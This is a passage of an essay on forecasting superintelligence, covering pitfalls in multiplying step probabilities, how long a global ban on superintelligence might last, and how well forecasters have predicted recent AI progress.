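A forecaster may also count the same difficulty twice. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* asked what the 60 percent for algorithms referred to. That figure seemed to include practical problems, such as algorithms taking too long to work, and later factors reduced the odds again for the same problems.

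Multiplying the probabilities of each step also leaves out alternative routes. If there are two independent ways to take a step, and each has a 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this by describing their steps in general terms. But they were pessimistic about AI speeding up progress in hardware, and they treated war only as an obstacle. War can also give a government the motive and the money to finish a project, as it did with the atomic bomb.

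Finally, a long list of steps exaggerates people's doubts, because most people are reluctant to write 97 percent when they could write 90. Ten steps at 97 percent each give a combined probability of 74 percent, while ten at 90 percent give 35 percent. The same method can make a ban on superintelligence look unlikely to work. Governments must want a ban, agree on its terms, define what it covers, detect violations and punish them. At 70 percent for each step, the chance of success is 17 percent. If someone divides only the claim they disbelieve into steps, their result partly reflects how many steps they thought of.

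### How long a ban would last

Even a forecaster who expects governments to agree on a ban needs to know how long it would hold. If it has the same chance of collapsing every year, the chance that it survives n years is

(1 − yearly chance of collapse)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 21% | 0.6% |
| 1% throughout | 74% | 37% |
| 1% at first, growing by a tenth every year | 18% | 0% |
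| 5% at first, shrinking by a tenth every year | 62% | 60% |

If bans had a constant 5 percent chance of ending each year, half would be gone within 14 years. At 1 percent, half would last 69 years, but most would still end within a century.

The rate is unlikely to stay constant, however. Cheaper chips and better algorithms could raise the risk of collapse over time, as in the third row. A ban that starts out quite safe is then more likely to collapse within 30 years than one with a constant 5 percent risk. The risk could also fall as inspectors become more skilled and the public gets used to the ban, as in the last row. That ban faces most of its risk early and will probably last if it survives the first few decades.

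The risk of the ban collapsing would also vary from year to year. It would jump after an election, during a war or when someone discovered a cheaper training method, and one such event could end every supporting agreement at once. A forecaster may not know the annual risk either. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent. The ban then has a 48 percent chance of lasting 30 years, compared with 40 percent if the annual risk is known to be 3 percent. If the ban does last 30 years, there is about a 78 percent chance that the annual risk was 1 percent.

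History gives only a rough idea of how likely a global pause is to collapse in a given year. Heninger's examples have lasted about 50 years. If half of all global pauses lasted at least that long, the yearly chance of collapse would be 1.4 percent. But his examples are pauses that lasted long enough for people to notice, and few involved a technology as tempting as superintelligence.

The collapse of a ban and the arrival of superintelligence are also different events. Developers might need years to rebuild their teams and data centres after a ban ended. Or someone might build a superintelligence in secret while the ban was still officially in force.

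### How good the forecasters have been

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd concludes that when company leaders promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been a pretty good forecast.

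Todd reports his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The actual score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and was more optimistic than most of its members.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in 2026, less than two years after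 the AI Impacts survey and about 28 years before its median estimate.

We shouldn't make every forecast earlier to correct for this. Todd studied a short period in which progress accelerated, when anyone who habitually predicted rapid progress would seem accurate. Good and Yudkowsky had that habit, and their dates for superintelligence were too early. Forecasters were also mostly right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Their underestimates of test scores are some evidence that superintelligence could exist sooner than people expect, but almost no evidence about whether governments will allow it.

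The AI Futures Project has one of the better records. By its own assessment, in August, events had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Its forecast dates have still changed a lot. In April 2025 the group's most likely year was 2027, though its median dates were later. According to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, the group put superintelligence at 2034 in an update published at the end of that December. Eleven months later it again forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but anyone who had planned around the 2034 date would have seen the group withdraw it within a year.

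The latest change also counts against the group's model. Even with the settings of the group's most optimistic forecaster, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group now thinks has happened. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find it, their estimate of 35 to 65 percent deserves less confidence than one from a model that had predicted the speed-up.

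Superforecasters' skill is real, but researchers have measured it over periods much shorter than 30 years, so it may not extend that far. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. AI systems have now matched superforecasters on one set of questions, and one system won a Metaculus tournament in September 2026. They may soon make forecasts much cheaper, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year before that win, it did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and questions about what would happen under a ban are conditional.

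Predictions that superintelligence will never be built are even harder to score. Building it would prove them wrong, but if nobody has built it by 2060, they might still be right, and so might a prediction of 2070.
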